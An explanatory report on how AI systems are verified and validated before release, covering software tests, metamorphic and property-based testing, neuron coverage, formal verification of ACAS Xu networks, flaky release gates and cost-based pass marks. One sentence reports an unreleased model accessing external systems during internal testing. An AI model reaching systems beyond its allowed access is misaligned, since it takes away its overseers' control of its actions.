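# Verification and validation of AI systems before release: software tests, metrics and audits compared

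## Release decisions and the three ways of judging readiness

Engineers use verification and validation to check whether a system is fit for release. Verification compares the system with its written specification, while validation compares it with what its intended use requires, regardless of the specification. Both terms come from software engineering and are older than most of the AI systems to which developers now apply them, such as chatbots, driving software and the large general-purpose models underlying many other products. The checks matter most just before release, when someone has to decide whether a system, or an updated version of it, is ready for the people who will use it or be affected by it.

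### Who decides, and what a mistake costs

For most software, the company that built the system decides whether to release it. A customer who commissioned the system may decide again on delivery, and in regulated fields such as medical devices an authority may have to agree. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, largely decide for themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, and top management approves or rejects the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay a release over safety concerns.

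Governments have so far played a smaller and less predictable part. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a review of frontier models before launch, but the review is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block anything, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the rules were still secret in September, though the big companies had read them. Other legal powers can reach further. Also in June, the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of concerns about their cybersecurity safeguards. The controls led Anthropic to restrict access for foreign nationals, but the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models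 for everyone, as Mitchell (2026) explained in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*.

A release decision can go wrong in two ways: releasing an unfit system, which harms users or bystanders, or holding back a fit one, which deprives people of something useful. The second error is harder to see because an unreleased system generates no incident reports. The Fable suspension gives some idea of what people lose when a system is withheld. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers lost access for about three weeks, until July 1. Whether the suspension was an error depends on how good the safeguards were in June, which can't be determined from the models' return.

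How much evidence to demand depends on how the harm from releasing an unfit system compares with the benefit lost by holding back a fit one. Call the harm H, the benefit B, and the probability that the system is unfit, given the evidence, p. The expected loss is p × H from releasing and (1 − p) × B from holding back, so release is the better choice only when p is below B / (B + H). If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, the decision-maker needs to be more than 99% sure that the system is fit. Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky (1982) likewise argued that software that controls aeroplane landings deserves more validation effort than a program that matches people for car pools.

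For frontier models, H and B can grow together. In April 2026 Anthropic published the test results of a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders wanted that ability, as attackers would have. Anthropic gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive work only, although its safety policy did not require this restriction. So developers often have more options than releasing a model or withholding it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model describes one model released in two forms, with extra safeguards on the version for general use.

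### The product right and the right product

In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as the question "Am I building the right product?"

A system can pass verification and still fail validation. UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of lecture slides, includes a sample requirement that train doors shall open when the train is stopped, with the success criterion that they open once ground speed is 0 mph. A controller that always did this would pass verification, but it would also open the doors onto the track when the train stopped at a red signal in a tunnel. It would fail validation because the requirement itself was wrong.

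The same slides also require the doors to stay closed "during all operational activities", which arguably includes a halt in a tunnel. But the success criterion for that requirement covers only speeds of 1 mph and above. The sensible intention was lost when somebody turned it into a condition a tester could check.

The slides give Boehm's formal definition of validation as evaluating finished software for compliance with its requirements, which is narrower than his question. By that definition, the door controller might also pass validation. Later standards moved closer to his question by defining validation in terms of intended use.

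### Four official terms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted that later definition in its *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on checking AI systems. The *Outline* relates four terms to one another.

| Term | Meaning in NIST's outline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The broadest term: determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria, by a documented method | A buyer compares software vendors |
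| Verification | Evaluation with the goal of ensuring that what the developers produced meets its specifications | A supplier checks a system against the client's specifications |
| Validation | Evaluation with the goal of ensuring that the product meets the requirements of its intended use | A buyer checks that a system meets its business needs |
| Testing | One method of evaluation: determining measurable characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure | An evaluator scores a system on how many inputs from a dataset it answers with the expected response |

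Verification and validation are goals, and testing is a method that can serve either. A developer can also validate a system without testing it, for instance by interviewing users. NIST adds that validation requires knowledge of the user and the context, while verification can be done from the specification. This makes validation harder for the maker of a general-purpose model, who often does not know what customers will build on it.

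These terms are not settled. In a final draft from the same summer, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC put evaluation beside testing rather than above it. ISO/IEC (2025) treat benchmarking, the scoring of systems on a shared set of tasks, as a kind of evaluation, whereas it would count as testing under NIST's example. The ISO/IEC draft went back to committee in October 2025. As of July 30, 2026, NIST had produced only the outline of its own standard. In a separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST again asks for comments on the definitions.

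*Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) points out that two professions use the word "testing" for different work. Machine-learning researchers test a model to estimate how accurate its predictions are. Software engineers test a system to see whether it behaves correctly, robustly and efficiently together with the other components around it. NIST's definition covers both. This report calls the engineers' work software tests and the researchers' work metric-based evaluation, because they support different conclusions. A failed software test shows that the system broke a stated requirement on a particular input. A score of 94% estimates how often the system is right across many inputs, but does not by itself show how the system handles any one of them.

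### Tests, metrics and audits

Imagine a railway company that wants to release an AI assistant to answer passengers' questions and pay refunds.

A software test is a repeatable procedure that runs a system on chosen inputs and returns pass or fail against a stated requirement. The railway might require that the assistant never pay a refund on an invalid ticket number. A tester writes forty requests with invalid numbers, runs them and checks whether the assistant pays any refunds. A single refund means a fail, and a pass shows only that the system met the requirement on those forty requests.

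Metric-based evaluation means estimating a quantity, such as accuracy or the rate of harmful answers, from a sample of cases and comparing it with a pass mark. The railway could draw 2,000 questions from its old correspondence and have staff grade the assistant's answers. If 94% were correct and the pass mark were 92%, the system would pass despite 120 wrong answers. The 94% is an uncertain estimate of how well the system answers questions of this kind in general, and it leads to a yes or no only because someone chose 92% as the pass mark.

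In an audit, people independent of those who built a system examine the system, its records or its developer against stated criteria and report a conclusion. Auditors at the railway might read the records of the refund test, ask who chose the 92% and when, interview the staff who graded the answers, and try the assistant themselves. They judge whether the system and the organisation behind it meet the criteria, and whether the developer's own evidence is credible. They give their verdict in a written opinion, which can include reservations. Outside testers are auditors only if they report a conclusion of their own. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to external groups, including government organisations, it used their results in its own risk assessment, so that testing was not an audit.

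### Why learned systems strain ordinary practice

Engineers developed verification for programs that people write line by line from a specification. Machine-learning systems differ from such programs in several ways, and each difference disrupts part of the verification process.

Nobody can write the full specification. The railway can state exactly when a refund is due, but not what counts as a helpful answer to a stranded passenger. NIST notes that developers cannot make some requirements precise enough to verify, and that the objectives of systems for high-level tasks are often hard to measure. An evaluator can leave a concept like helpfulness loosely defined and survey users about their satisfaction, which usually loses some precision. Or the evaluator can break the concept into narrow measures that a computer can score, and risk missing what users cared about.

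An AI system's behaviour also comes from data. According to Marijan and Gotlieb, programmers build ordinary code deductively, from rules, whereas a learning algorithm infers the system's logic from examples. The training data can therefore contain a fault even when every line of code is correct. Reviewing the code will not reveal that fault, and reviewing the data is often impractical because the dataset may be too large or partly unavailable.

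A system of this kind can also respond differently to the same input from one run to the next, so a test that passes once may fail when repeated. If the railway's assistant pays a bad refund on one run in twenty, a single run of the test will miss the fault 95% of the time, and ten runs will all pass about 60% of the time (0.95^10). A tester who runs the test hundreds of times and counts the failures has begun to do metric-based evaluation. Marijan and Gotlieb attribute both this variation and the changes in a system that keeps learning to non-determinism, but it is better to treat the two separately, because many released models give varying answers even though they do not learn while in use. For many tasks there is also no expected output to compare with, which engineers call the test oracle problem.

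Finally, the parts of an AI system are hard to check separately. Engineers usually manage a complicated system by testing each component alone and then testing the connections. That works when a component behaves predictably enough for others to rely on it. According to NIST's outline, AI models often do not, because their behaviour is hard to predict, and so is their effect on whatever a developer builds on top of them. Models in the same system can also influence one another's training. Knowledge is split between the developer, who understands the model but may never learn how a reseller's customers use it, and those customers, who know their own needs but lack the technical insight. A mathematical proof of correct behaviour would avoid much of this difficulty, but NIST considers formal verification of large models generally infeasible.

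Checking is still useful, but most findings about learned systems are probabilities, so somebody has to decide in advance which probability is good enough.

### The acceptance criterion and its four dates

That decision takes the form of an acceptance criterion, a condition for release that is fixed before anyone knows the results. "No refunds on invalid tickets" and the 92% pass mark are both acceptance criteria. Adrion and colleagues advised software teams to settle their validation requirements at the start of a project. Fixing the criteria early matters because a team that chooses the pass mark after seeing the score can always choose one that the system clears.

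But fixing a criterion early lengthens the time between writing it and using the system. Four dates matter: when somebody writes the criterion, when evaluators measure the system, when the developer releases it, and when people use it. Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented example.

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. One threshold concerns models that could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. It is not strictly an acceptance criterion, because Anthropic may still release a model that crosses it if it judges the safeguards sufficient. However, it has the same four dates. Several snapshots of the model (versions saved at different points in training) were measured after the policy was adopted. Anthropic then concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold,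 but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It released the model to the partners on April 7, and they began using it after that.

Anthropic's staff had been working with an early version since February 24, six weeks before the partners got theirs. Staff are users too, so this was a small release, and Anthropic preceded it with a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. The precaution was reasonable. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its research controls after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of one type and began preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, so the first of the four dates will recur for its next models.

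The system or its surroundings can change in each interval. Between the writing of a criterion and the measurement, the developers may build a system unlike the one the criterion was meant for. They may also keep adjusting the system after measurement, so it matters that most of the results Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview came from the final snapshot. After release, the system's surroundings change, which is a form of what engineers call drift. ISO/IEC give the example of self-driving cars, which developers have tested on roads full of human drivers. As more self-driving cars join the traffic, each of them meets conditions that did not exist during testing, and it becomes hard to specify the correct result of a test in advance.

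## Software tests and formal proofs

Every software test needs a rule for deciding whether an output is right. Engineers can easily write that rule for much of an AI product, because most of the product is ordinary code. The railway's assistant, for example, combines a language model with a surrounding program, called the harness, that loads the fare rules, passes questions to the model and carries out the refunds it proposes. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, studied ten popular open-source agents, systems that let a language model act through other software. On average, only 22% of the lines of code depended on the model's output. Engineers can test the rest much as they would any other program.

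### Testing the parts and the whole

A unit test runs one small piece of code by itself. The railway could give its data pipeline a fare file with a missing price and check that the pipeline rejects it. It could also call the payment function from an account without permission to issue refunds and check that no money moves. Neither test runs the model, so the result is the same every time.

An integration test runs several components together. Testers often replace the language model with a mock, a stand-in that returns scripted replies. For example, the mock might return a refund request with no amount, and the test would pass if the harness stopped the request before it reached the payment system. This works well for output formats and for tool calls (the model's requests to other software), because a valid request has fixed fields that a program can check. It does not show how often the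 real model sends a bad request.

A system test runs the complete product, including the real model. For example, a tester might ask for a refund in everyday English, then check the ledger to see whether the right sum went to the right customer. Some faults appear only at this level. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, explain that low accuracy often comes from the training data, the learning program and the software library in combination, so testing any one of them alone may reveal nothing. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, describe the same difficulty in agents, which often fail because of interactions between planner, memory, tools and users. A system test can expose these failures, but finding the cause is often hard.

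A regression test repeats an earlier test after a change to check that the change has not broken anything. The change can be as small as one new sentence in the model's instructions. A sentence that makes the assistant politer might also make it more generous with refunds, and nothing in the code would reveal the connection. It is therefore risky to rerun only the tests for the edited part, as engineers often do with ordinary software.

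Existing tests cover some parts of an agent much better than others. Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 points where the harness chooses what to do based on the model's output, and recorded whether the developers' tests exercised every possible choice. The tests did so for half of the policy checks, which include permissions, though the sample contained only 30 of these. The figure was 38% for the code that handles tool calls, 18% for error recovery and 14% for orchestration, the code that decides which step comes next. Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because their format is explicit, whereas orchestration depends on everything earlier in the task.

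### When nobody knows the right answer

The refund tests above have a clear test oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct, because a ledger entry is either right or wrong. To decide whether an answer to a stranded passenger is helpful, the tester would need a human judge, who is slow and may disagree with other judges, or a second model, which also makes mistakes. Some systems are built to produce answers that nobody has yet. Zhang and colleagues cite Davis and Weyuker's observation that anyone who already had the right answers would not bother to build such a system.

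Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, avoids part of this problem. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then compares the two outputs, neither of which has to be known in advance.

Suppose a passenger with a discounted return ticket, valid on three companies' trains, misses a connection and arrives 50 minutes late. Working out the correct refund might take a clerk half an hour. But the tester may know that, under the railway's rules, a longer delay never earns a smaller refund. If r(d) is the refund for a delay of d minutes, then r(50) ≤ r(70) must hold. The tester sends the passenger's message twice, changing only the number of minutes:

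- With a delay of 50 minutes, the assistant offers £18.
- With a delay of 70 minutes, the assistant offers £12.

At least one of these amounts must be wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the correct refund for either delay. The test does not show which amount is wrong, and it can miss errors. If the assistant had offered £18 both times, it would have passed, even if the passenger was owed £30. The relation also needs to be validated, because if the railway replaces cash with a travel voucher after an hour, a smaller cash refund for the longer delay could be correct.

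Metamorphic testing is an old method that suits systems whose wording varies from run to run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends it for agents, together with property-based testing, in which a program generates many inputs and checks a rule that every output must obey. For the assistant, one such rule is that a refund never exceeds the fare. According to the same paper, some recent tools apply these ideas to parts of an agent, but no framework yet manages random variation across prompts, models, tools, memory and the outside environment together.

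### Behavioural checklists

A behavioural checklist organises tests by the abilities a system should have, such as handling negation or ignoring typing errors. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known version, CheckList, in *Beyond Accuracy*. For each ability, the tester writes simple cases with known answers, changes to the input that should not affect the answer, and changes that should shift it in a known direction. The last two are metamorphic relations. Templates then turn each idea into hundreds of test sentences.

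Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to models that classify text as positive or negative. One research model was about 93% accurate on a standard benchmark but failed about 85% of the cases with a negation at the end, such as a sentence saying that the writer expected a terrible flight but did not have one. Three commercial services failed 90% to 100% of these cases. A benchmark average can hide this weakness because few sentences in the benchmark have this form.

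In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. A Microsoft team also found new bugs in a commercial model that it had already tested extensively. These models are several generations old and their particular mistakes are a poor guide to current systems, but the method remains more relevant. A failure rate of 85% on the sentences in a template does not mean that the model fails 85% of its users, because the tester chose the template to be difficult and real users may seldom write that way.

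### Coverage, and whether it means anything for a neural network

Code coverage, the share of a program that runs during testing, helps testers see what their tests have left out. Line coverage counts lines, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. If the refund code treats adults and children differently and every test involves an adult, branch coverage will reveal the gap. Tests with high coverage can still miss faults, because a test can run a line without checking its result. Mutation testing directly measures how well tests catch faults. A tool plants small faults in the code, for instance by changing "less than" to "greater than", and counts how many make a test fail.

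Neither measure works well inside a neural network. The network's behaviour lies in its learned numbers, and nearly every input runs the same lines of code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *DeepXplore*: ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the code of each network they examined but activated fewer than 34% of its neurons. They proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input:

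neuron coverage = (neurons activated by at least one test) / (all neurons)

Their tool searched for inputs that activated new neurons and made several networks trained for the same task disagree. The disagreement served as the oracle, since at least one network had to be wrong. According to Zhang and colleagues, the tool found thousands of errors in driving systems. But because it searched for disagreement as well as neuron coverage, its success did not show that coverage had helped.

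Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested neural networks on natural inputs instead of ones built to fool the network, and found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of errors it exposed (*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*). Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) changed existing methods for generating misleading inputs so that they also rewarded activating more neurons, then compared the resulting test sets (*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*). Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs, and wrong answers that were more concentrated in a few categories. There is therefore little evidence for a release criterion such as "95% neuron coverage".

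Coverage makes more sense for the harness. In the ten agents that Xiong and colleagues recently studied, the developers' tests ran an average of 44% of the lines that depended on model output. The tests detected only 34% of the faults planted in those lines. About 38% of the planted faults were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that tests ran without failing.

Xiong and colleagues then built a tool that uses a language model to write tests for the neglected code. Its tests detected 43 of 250 past bugs in the agents, while those from the best competing tool detected 2. In the latest versions of the agents, it found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. Better coverage of the harness therefore finds real faults, although the tool's tests still missed more than four-fifths of the past bugs.

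### Random variation at the release gate

Teams often combine their regression tests into a release gate, a suite that the system must pass in full. This works badly when the system's behaviour varies between runs. If a gate has 200 tests and the system passes each of them 99% of the time, it will pass all of them in only about 13% of attempts (0.99^200), assuming the failures are independent. The gate would block the other 87% of attempts even if the system had not changed. To pass the gate 90% of the time, the system would have to pass each test about 99.95% of the time.

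Developers cannot always turn the variation off. Greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next piece of text, should give the same answer every time. But *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that outputs can still vary with how a server groups requests for processing. That study compared two versions of several bug-fixing agents, with one run per bug in the main experiment. Because an agent could fix or miss any single bug by luck, the researchers repeated the comparison twice with one of their two models.

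A common remedy is to rerun a failed test and accept a pass on the second attempt. This greatly reduces false alarms, but it also hides real deterioration. Suppose an update lowers one test's pass rate from 99% to 80%. The table compares three rules for this case, again assuming independent runs.

| Rule for each test | Chance that an unchanged system passes all 200 tests | Chance that the worsened test fails |
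|---|---|---|
| One run, which must pass | 13% | 20% |
| One rerun allowed after a failure | 98% | 4% |
| Twenty runs, of which at least 18 must pass | 82% | 79% |

Running each test twenty times is the best compromise of the three, but the suite then needs 4,000 runs instead of 200, which can be slow and expensive with a language model. Each result is also only an estimate, subject to sampling error like any other score.

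*AgentAssay* (2026) makes this change of approach explicit for agents, arguing that a tester should ask whether the system passes with sufficient probability, because a single pass or failure may be due to chance. It also distinguishes measuring how good an agent is from regression testing, which detects whether the agent has got worse.

The tester may also be an AI system. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests the infotainment systems in cars. Its developers ran six test scenarios five times each under identical conditions, and three of the scenarios gave the same outcome every time. Scenarios with one to three navigation steps were stable, while those with more than seven were less stable. Runs of the same scenario never reached different verdicts, but some ended in an error without a verdict. A release gate that relies on such an agent therefore needs a rule for unfinished runs.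 Counting them as failures will block good systems, while ignoring them will leave the longest and most complicated scenarios partly untested.

Measuring a test's consistency by running it repeatedly takes time. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents* (2025) proposes estimating consistency from how reliably each agent does its own part of the work, and advises against running a test whose estimate is low. Long tests are the least consistent because they have more steps that can fail. If each of ten steps succeeds 97% of the time, all ten succeed only 74% of the time.

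Tests can also tolerate small differences in the output itself. Numerical results in machine learning often differ slightly between runs, so developers accept any value close enough to the expected one, for example one that agrees to three decimal places. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which up to a quarter of the checks in deep-learning libraries worked this way. Such a margin makes sense for a predicted delay, where a few seconds do not matter, but not for a refund on an invalid ticket. Allowing two failures in twenty runs of the refund test would mean accepting a system that had paid out money it should not have, so any failure should block the release.

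### Proving a property: the ACAS Xu networks

A test checks the inputs that somebody chose, while formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range. Researchers have applied formal verification most often to ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. The original system used a very large lookup table, and a set of 45 small neural networks approximates that table.

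Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft. It returns five scores, one for each possible piece of advice: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

A property consists of a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. One property, as described by the engineering software company MathWorks, is that the network advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Another covers an aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching, when "clear of conflict" would be dangerous advice. In that case, the score for "clear of conflict", y₁, must not be the lowest of the five. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) expresses this as a requirement that at least one of y₂ to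 y₅ be no greater than y₁.

The solver, the program that does the verification, negates the property and searches for an input in the range that makes y₁ lower than all four other scores. Any such input is a counterexample, which engineers can confirm by running it through the network. If the solver shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

A tiny network shows how a solver can do this without trying every input. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and it has two neurons, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative:

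- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, −x)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The property is that y never exceeds 1.5. The solver first bounds each neuron's output between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it allows for both neurons being active at once, which cannot happen. So the solver splits the range at x = 0. When x is positive, h₂ is zero, and when x is negative, h₁ is zero, so y is at most 1 in both halves. Together the halves cover every input, which completes the proof. If the property were instead that y never exceeds 0.8, a search would soon find a counterexample such as x = 0.9, where y is 0.9.

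An ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons. Each can be active or inactive, which gives up to 2^300 combinations, far too many to examine separately. Good solvers calculate tight bounds, so one calculation can settle many combinations, and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

### How far the solvers reach

An annual competition measures progress in verifying neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Eleven teams took part, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The ACAS Xu set has 186 combinations of a network and a property. Early solvers took from seconds to days on each, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186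 with a limit of about two minutes each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample need not mean that the network is dangerous, because the competition applies four of the properties to all 45 networks, including some for which the property may not have been intended.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The winning tool proved all 18 properties set for this network, each concerning small changes to the pixels of a particular image. Size is only part of what makes a network hard to verify. No tool proved any property of the networks for recognising traffic signs, which had fewer than 2 million parameters, although the best tool found counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases.

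Proofs of this kind can also give a much lower figure than an accuracy score. One image classifier in the competition was right on about 83.5% of images, but a solver could prove for only 66% that it would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. The solver ran out of time on nearly 7% of the images, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

Verification tools can also have bugs. The competition's organisers marked 94 answers from one of the leading tools, and one from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Most disputes arise when one tool finds a counterexample to a property that another reported as proved, so a false proof can go undetected if no tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of two small image models, while the overall winner reported 123. Ladner and colleagues note that the designers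 of that set had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the set may not expose false proofs. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition, which is a reason to treat its perfect result with caution. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

Another limitation is that solvers often treat a network's numbers as exact, whereas computers round them, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, which describes a new standard language for writing properties. A property that holds by a tiny margin in the solver's calculations may therefore fail when the network actually runs.

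Large language models are still far beyond what formal verifiers can handle. Even a small one with 7 billion parameters is about 50 times the size of the largest network in the competition, and its inputs are harder to describe. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^47 possible texts ten pieces long. The paper concludes that verification needs a domain with more structure, such as texts that follow a formal grammar.

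For now, researchers verify smaller components that could be used alongside a language model. One set in the competition covers two tiny classifiers, which could help a chatbot recognise medical questions or questions about whether it is human. The best tools settled all 1,080 properties, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. But a separate, unverified model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proofs cover only the steps after that. Some counterexamples may therefore be lists of numbers that don't correspond to any sentence a person could write.

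### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property and inputs that somebody specified. In the train-door example, a proof that the doors always open at 0 mph would have been valid, and the doors would still have opened in a tunnel. The standard properties for ACAS Xu are similarly limited. They concern one piece of advice at one moment, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move in response. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, therefore proposed a benchmark that includes the aircraft's motion. Even that would not cover a faulty sensor unless the model included sensor faults.

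The available language also limits which properties people write. Verification of the ACAS Xu networks usually sets a separate range for each input. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) gives an example of a property that does not fit this form because it depends on how the two aircraft's speeds compare. Metamorphic relations, such as the one about train delays, were awkward to write because they compare two runs of the same network, and the first version of the competition's language allowed only one. Researchers worked around this by merging two copies into a larger network, but as Roy and colleagues point out, the network they verified was no longer the one in use. The new version of the language removes the one-run restriction.

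For the railway, formal methods would be most useful in the harness. Engineers could prove that the payment code never pays a refund without a valid ticket number, whatever the model outputs. That proof would give a much stronger guarantee than passing forty test requests, and it would not require anyone to understand the model. It would not show whether the assistant refuses refunds to people who deserve them.

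### Which tests developers actually write

Developers use some of these methods more than others. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines 50 interview and survey studies with more than 4,758 participants. In 19 of the studies, practitioners said that the lack of specifications made models hard to test, and many struggled to decide how many and what kinds of mistakes were acceptable. In eight, they said that testing pipelines, whole systems and interactions between models was difficult and often neglected. Some systems failed even though the model had given the right answer, because the code around it handled errors badly. The counts show how many studies mentioned each problem, not exactly how common it is.

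Openja and colleagues read the tests in 11 open-source machine-learning projects and found that they covered 17 properties. Developers frequently tested only about a fifth to a third of these, including correctness, consistency and efficiency. The share for bias and fairness was at most 6%, in recommendation systems, and the share for security and privacy was at most 2%.

AI agents bring new risks, but testing has not yet changed to match them. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that tests for extreme inputs, deliberate attacks and failures across several tool calls were rare. Companies may run tests that they do not publish, so commercial products could be better tested.

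The differences between projects suggest that much of the gap is avoidable. Among the ten agents that Xiong and colleagues studied, the tests for a coding agent called Kimi Code ran 93% of the lines that depend on model output and caught 71% of the planted faults. The tests for RD-Agent, which automates research and development, ran 5% of such lines and caught 4% of the faults. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable stand-ins, or mocks, for the model, its tools and its servers, which made realistic test situations easy to set up. The developers of OpenClaw, a much larger general-purpose agent, had also written many mocks, but these were less organised, and their tests caught 53% of the planted faults.

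## Metric-based evaluation and the pass mark

A refund on an invalid ticket is always wrong, so a single failed test can block a release. For most qualities of an AI system, some mistakes are tolerable, and evaluators have to estimate how many the system makes. In metric-based evaluation, they choose a quality, collect cases, label each case with the right answer, compute a metric and compare it with a pass mark. A mistake at any step can change the decision, and nobody can spot it from the final number alone.

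### From a quality to a score

Suppose the railway wants its assistant to recognise urgent messages, such as one from a passenger who has fallen ill on a train, and hand them to staff. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to start by defining precisely the quality they want to measure and stating what that definition leaves out. The railway would have to decide, for instance, whether a message from a passenger about to miss a flight counts as urgent.

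The test cases should match the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions the system will meet in real use. The railway therefore draws 500 messages at random from the past month. A score describes only the kind of cases in the sample. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of California's self-driving car reports, in which companies listed how often their test vehicles left autonomous mode. Each company chose its own vehicles, routes and conditions, so a low rate could reflect easy roads as much as good software.

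Staff then label each message as urgent or not, preferably with two people labelling each one independently. If they disagree about one message in twenty, part of the assistant's measured error comes from uncertainty about what "urgent" means.

Say that 50 of the 500 messages are urgent and the assistant gives these results:

| | Urgent | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant flags the message | 35 | 25 |
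| Assistant does not flag it | 15 | 425 |

Several metrics summarise this table:

- Accuracy is the share of all messages that the assistant classifies correctly: (35 + 425) / 500 = 92%.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of urgent messages that it flags: 35 / 50 = 70%.
- Specificity is the share of non-urgent messages that it leaves alone: 425 / 450 = 94%.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are urgent: 35 / 60 = 58%.

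An accuracy of 92% is only two points above the 90% that an assistant would score by never flagging anything. Accuracy counts a missed emergency and a needless alarm as equal mistakes. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) point out that the popular F1 score, which combines precision and recall, has the same weakness. They read 200 research papers on language and vision models and found that most of the common metrics shared it.

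### Deriving the pass mark from the cost of errors

This assistant would pass if the mark were 90% accuracy, but it is hard to say why 90% should be enough. A better pass mark would be based on the cost of each kind of mistake. For example, a missed urgent message might cost £500 on average, including harm to the passenger, while a needless handover might cost £5 in staff time.

Classifiers usually give each case a score and flag those above some threshold. If the railway lowers the threshold, the assistant catches more emergencies and raises more false alarms:

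| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages caught, out of 50 | 35 | 48 |
| Needless handovers, out of 450 | 25 | 58 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 88% |
| F1 score | 64% | 62% |
| Cost of errors | £7,625 | £1,290 |

The lower threshold fails the 90% mark and has the worse F1 score, yet its mistakes cost about a sixth as much.

The railway can also compare both settings with having no assistant. If staff read every message and caught every emergency, the 450 unnecessary readings would cost £2,250, which is less than the original setting costs. With 58 needless handovers, the assistant is cheaper than the manual process if it misses no more than three urgent messages, because a fourth would bring the cost to £2,290. The railway could therefore require a sensitivity of at least 94% at that rate of false alarms. Because this mark is based on costs, anyone who thinks £500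 is too low for a missed urgent message can argue for a stricter one. The mark also depends on about one message in ten being urgent, which may not stay true after release.

Other uses need different pass marks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of hiring software, where one employer may want high recall to avoid missing good candidates, while another may want high precision to avoid interviewing weak ones. Low recall does much of its harm to rejected applicants, so an employer that considers only its own interests will set the pass mark for recall too low.

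### Grading open-ended answers

When no single answer is correct, as with advice to a stranded passenger, evaluators replace the label with a rubric, a list of criteria the grader applies. The railway's rubric might require an answer to name the next available train, mention any right to compensation and not invent rules.

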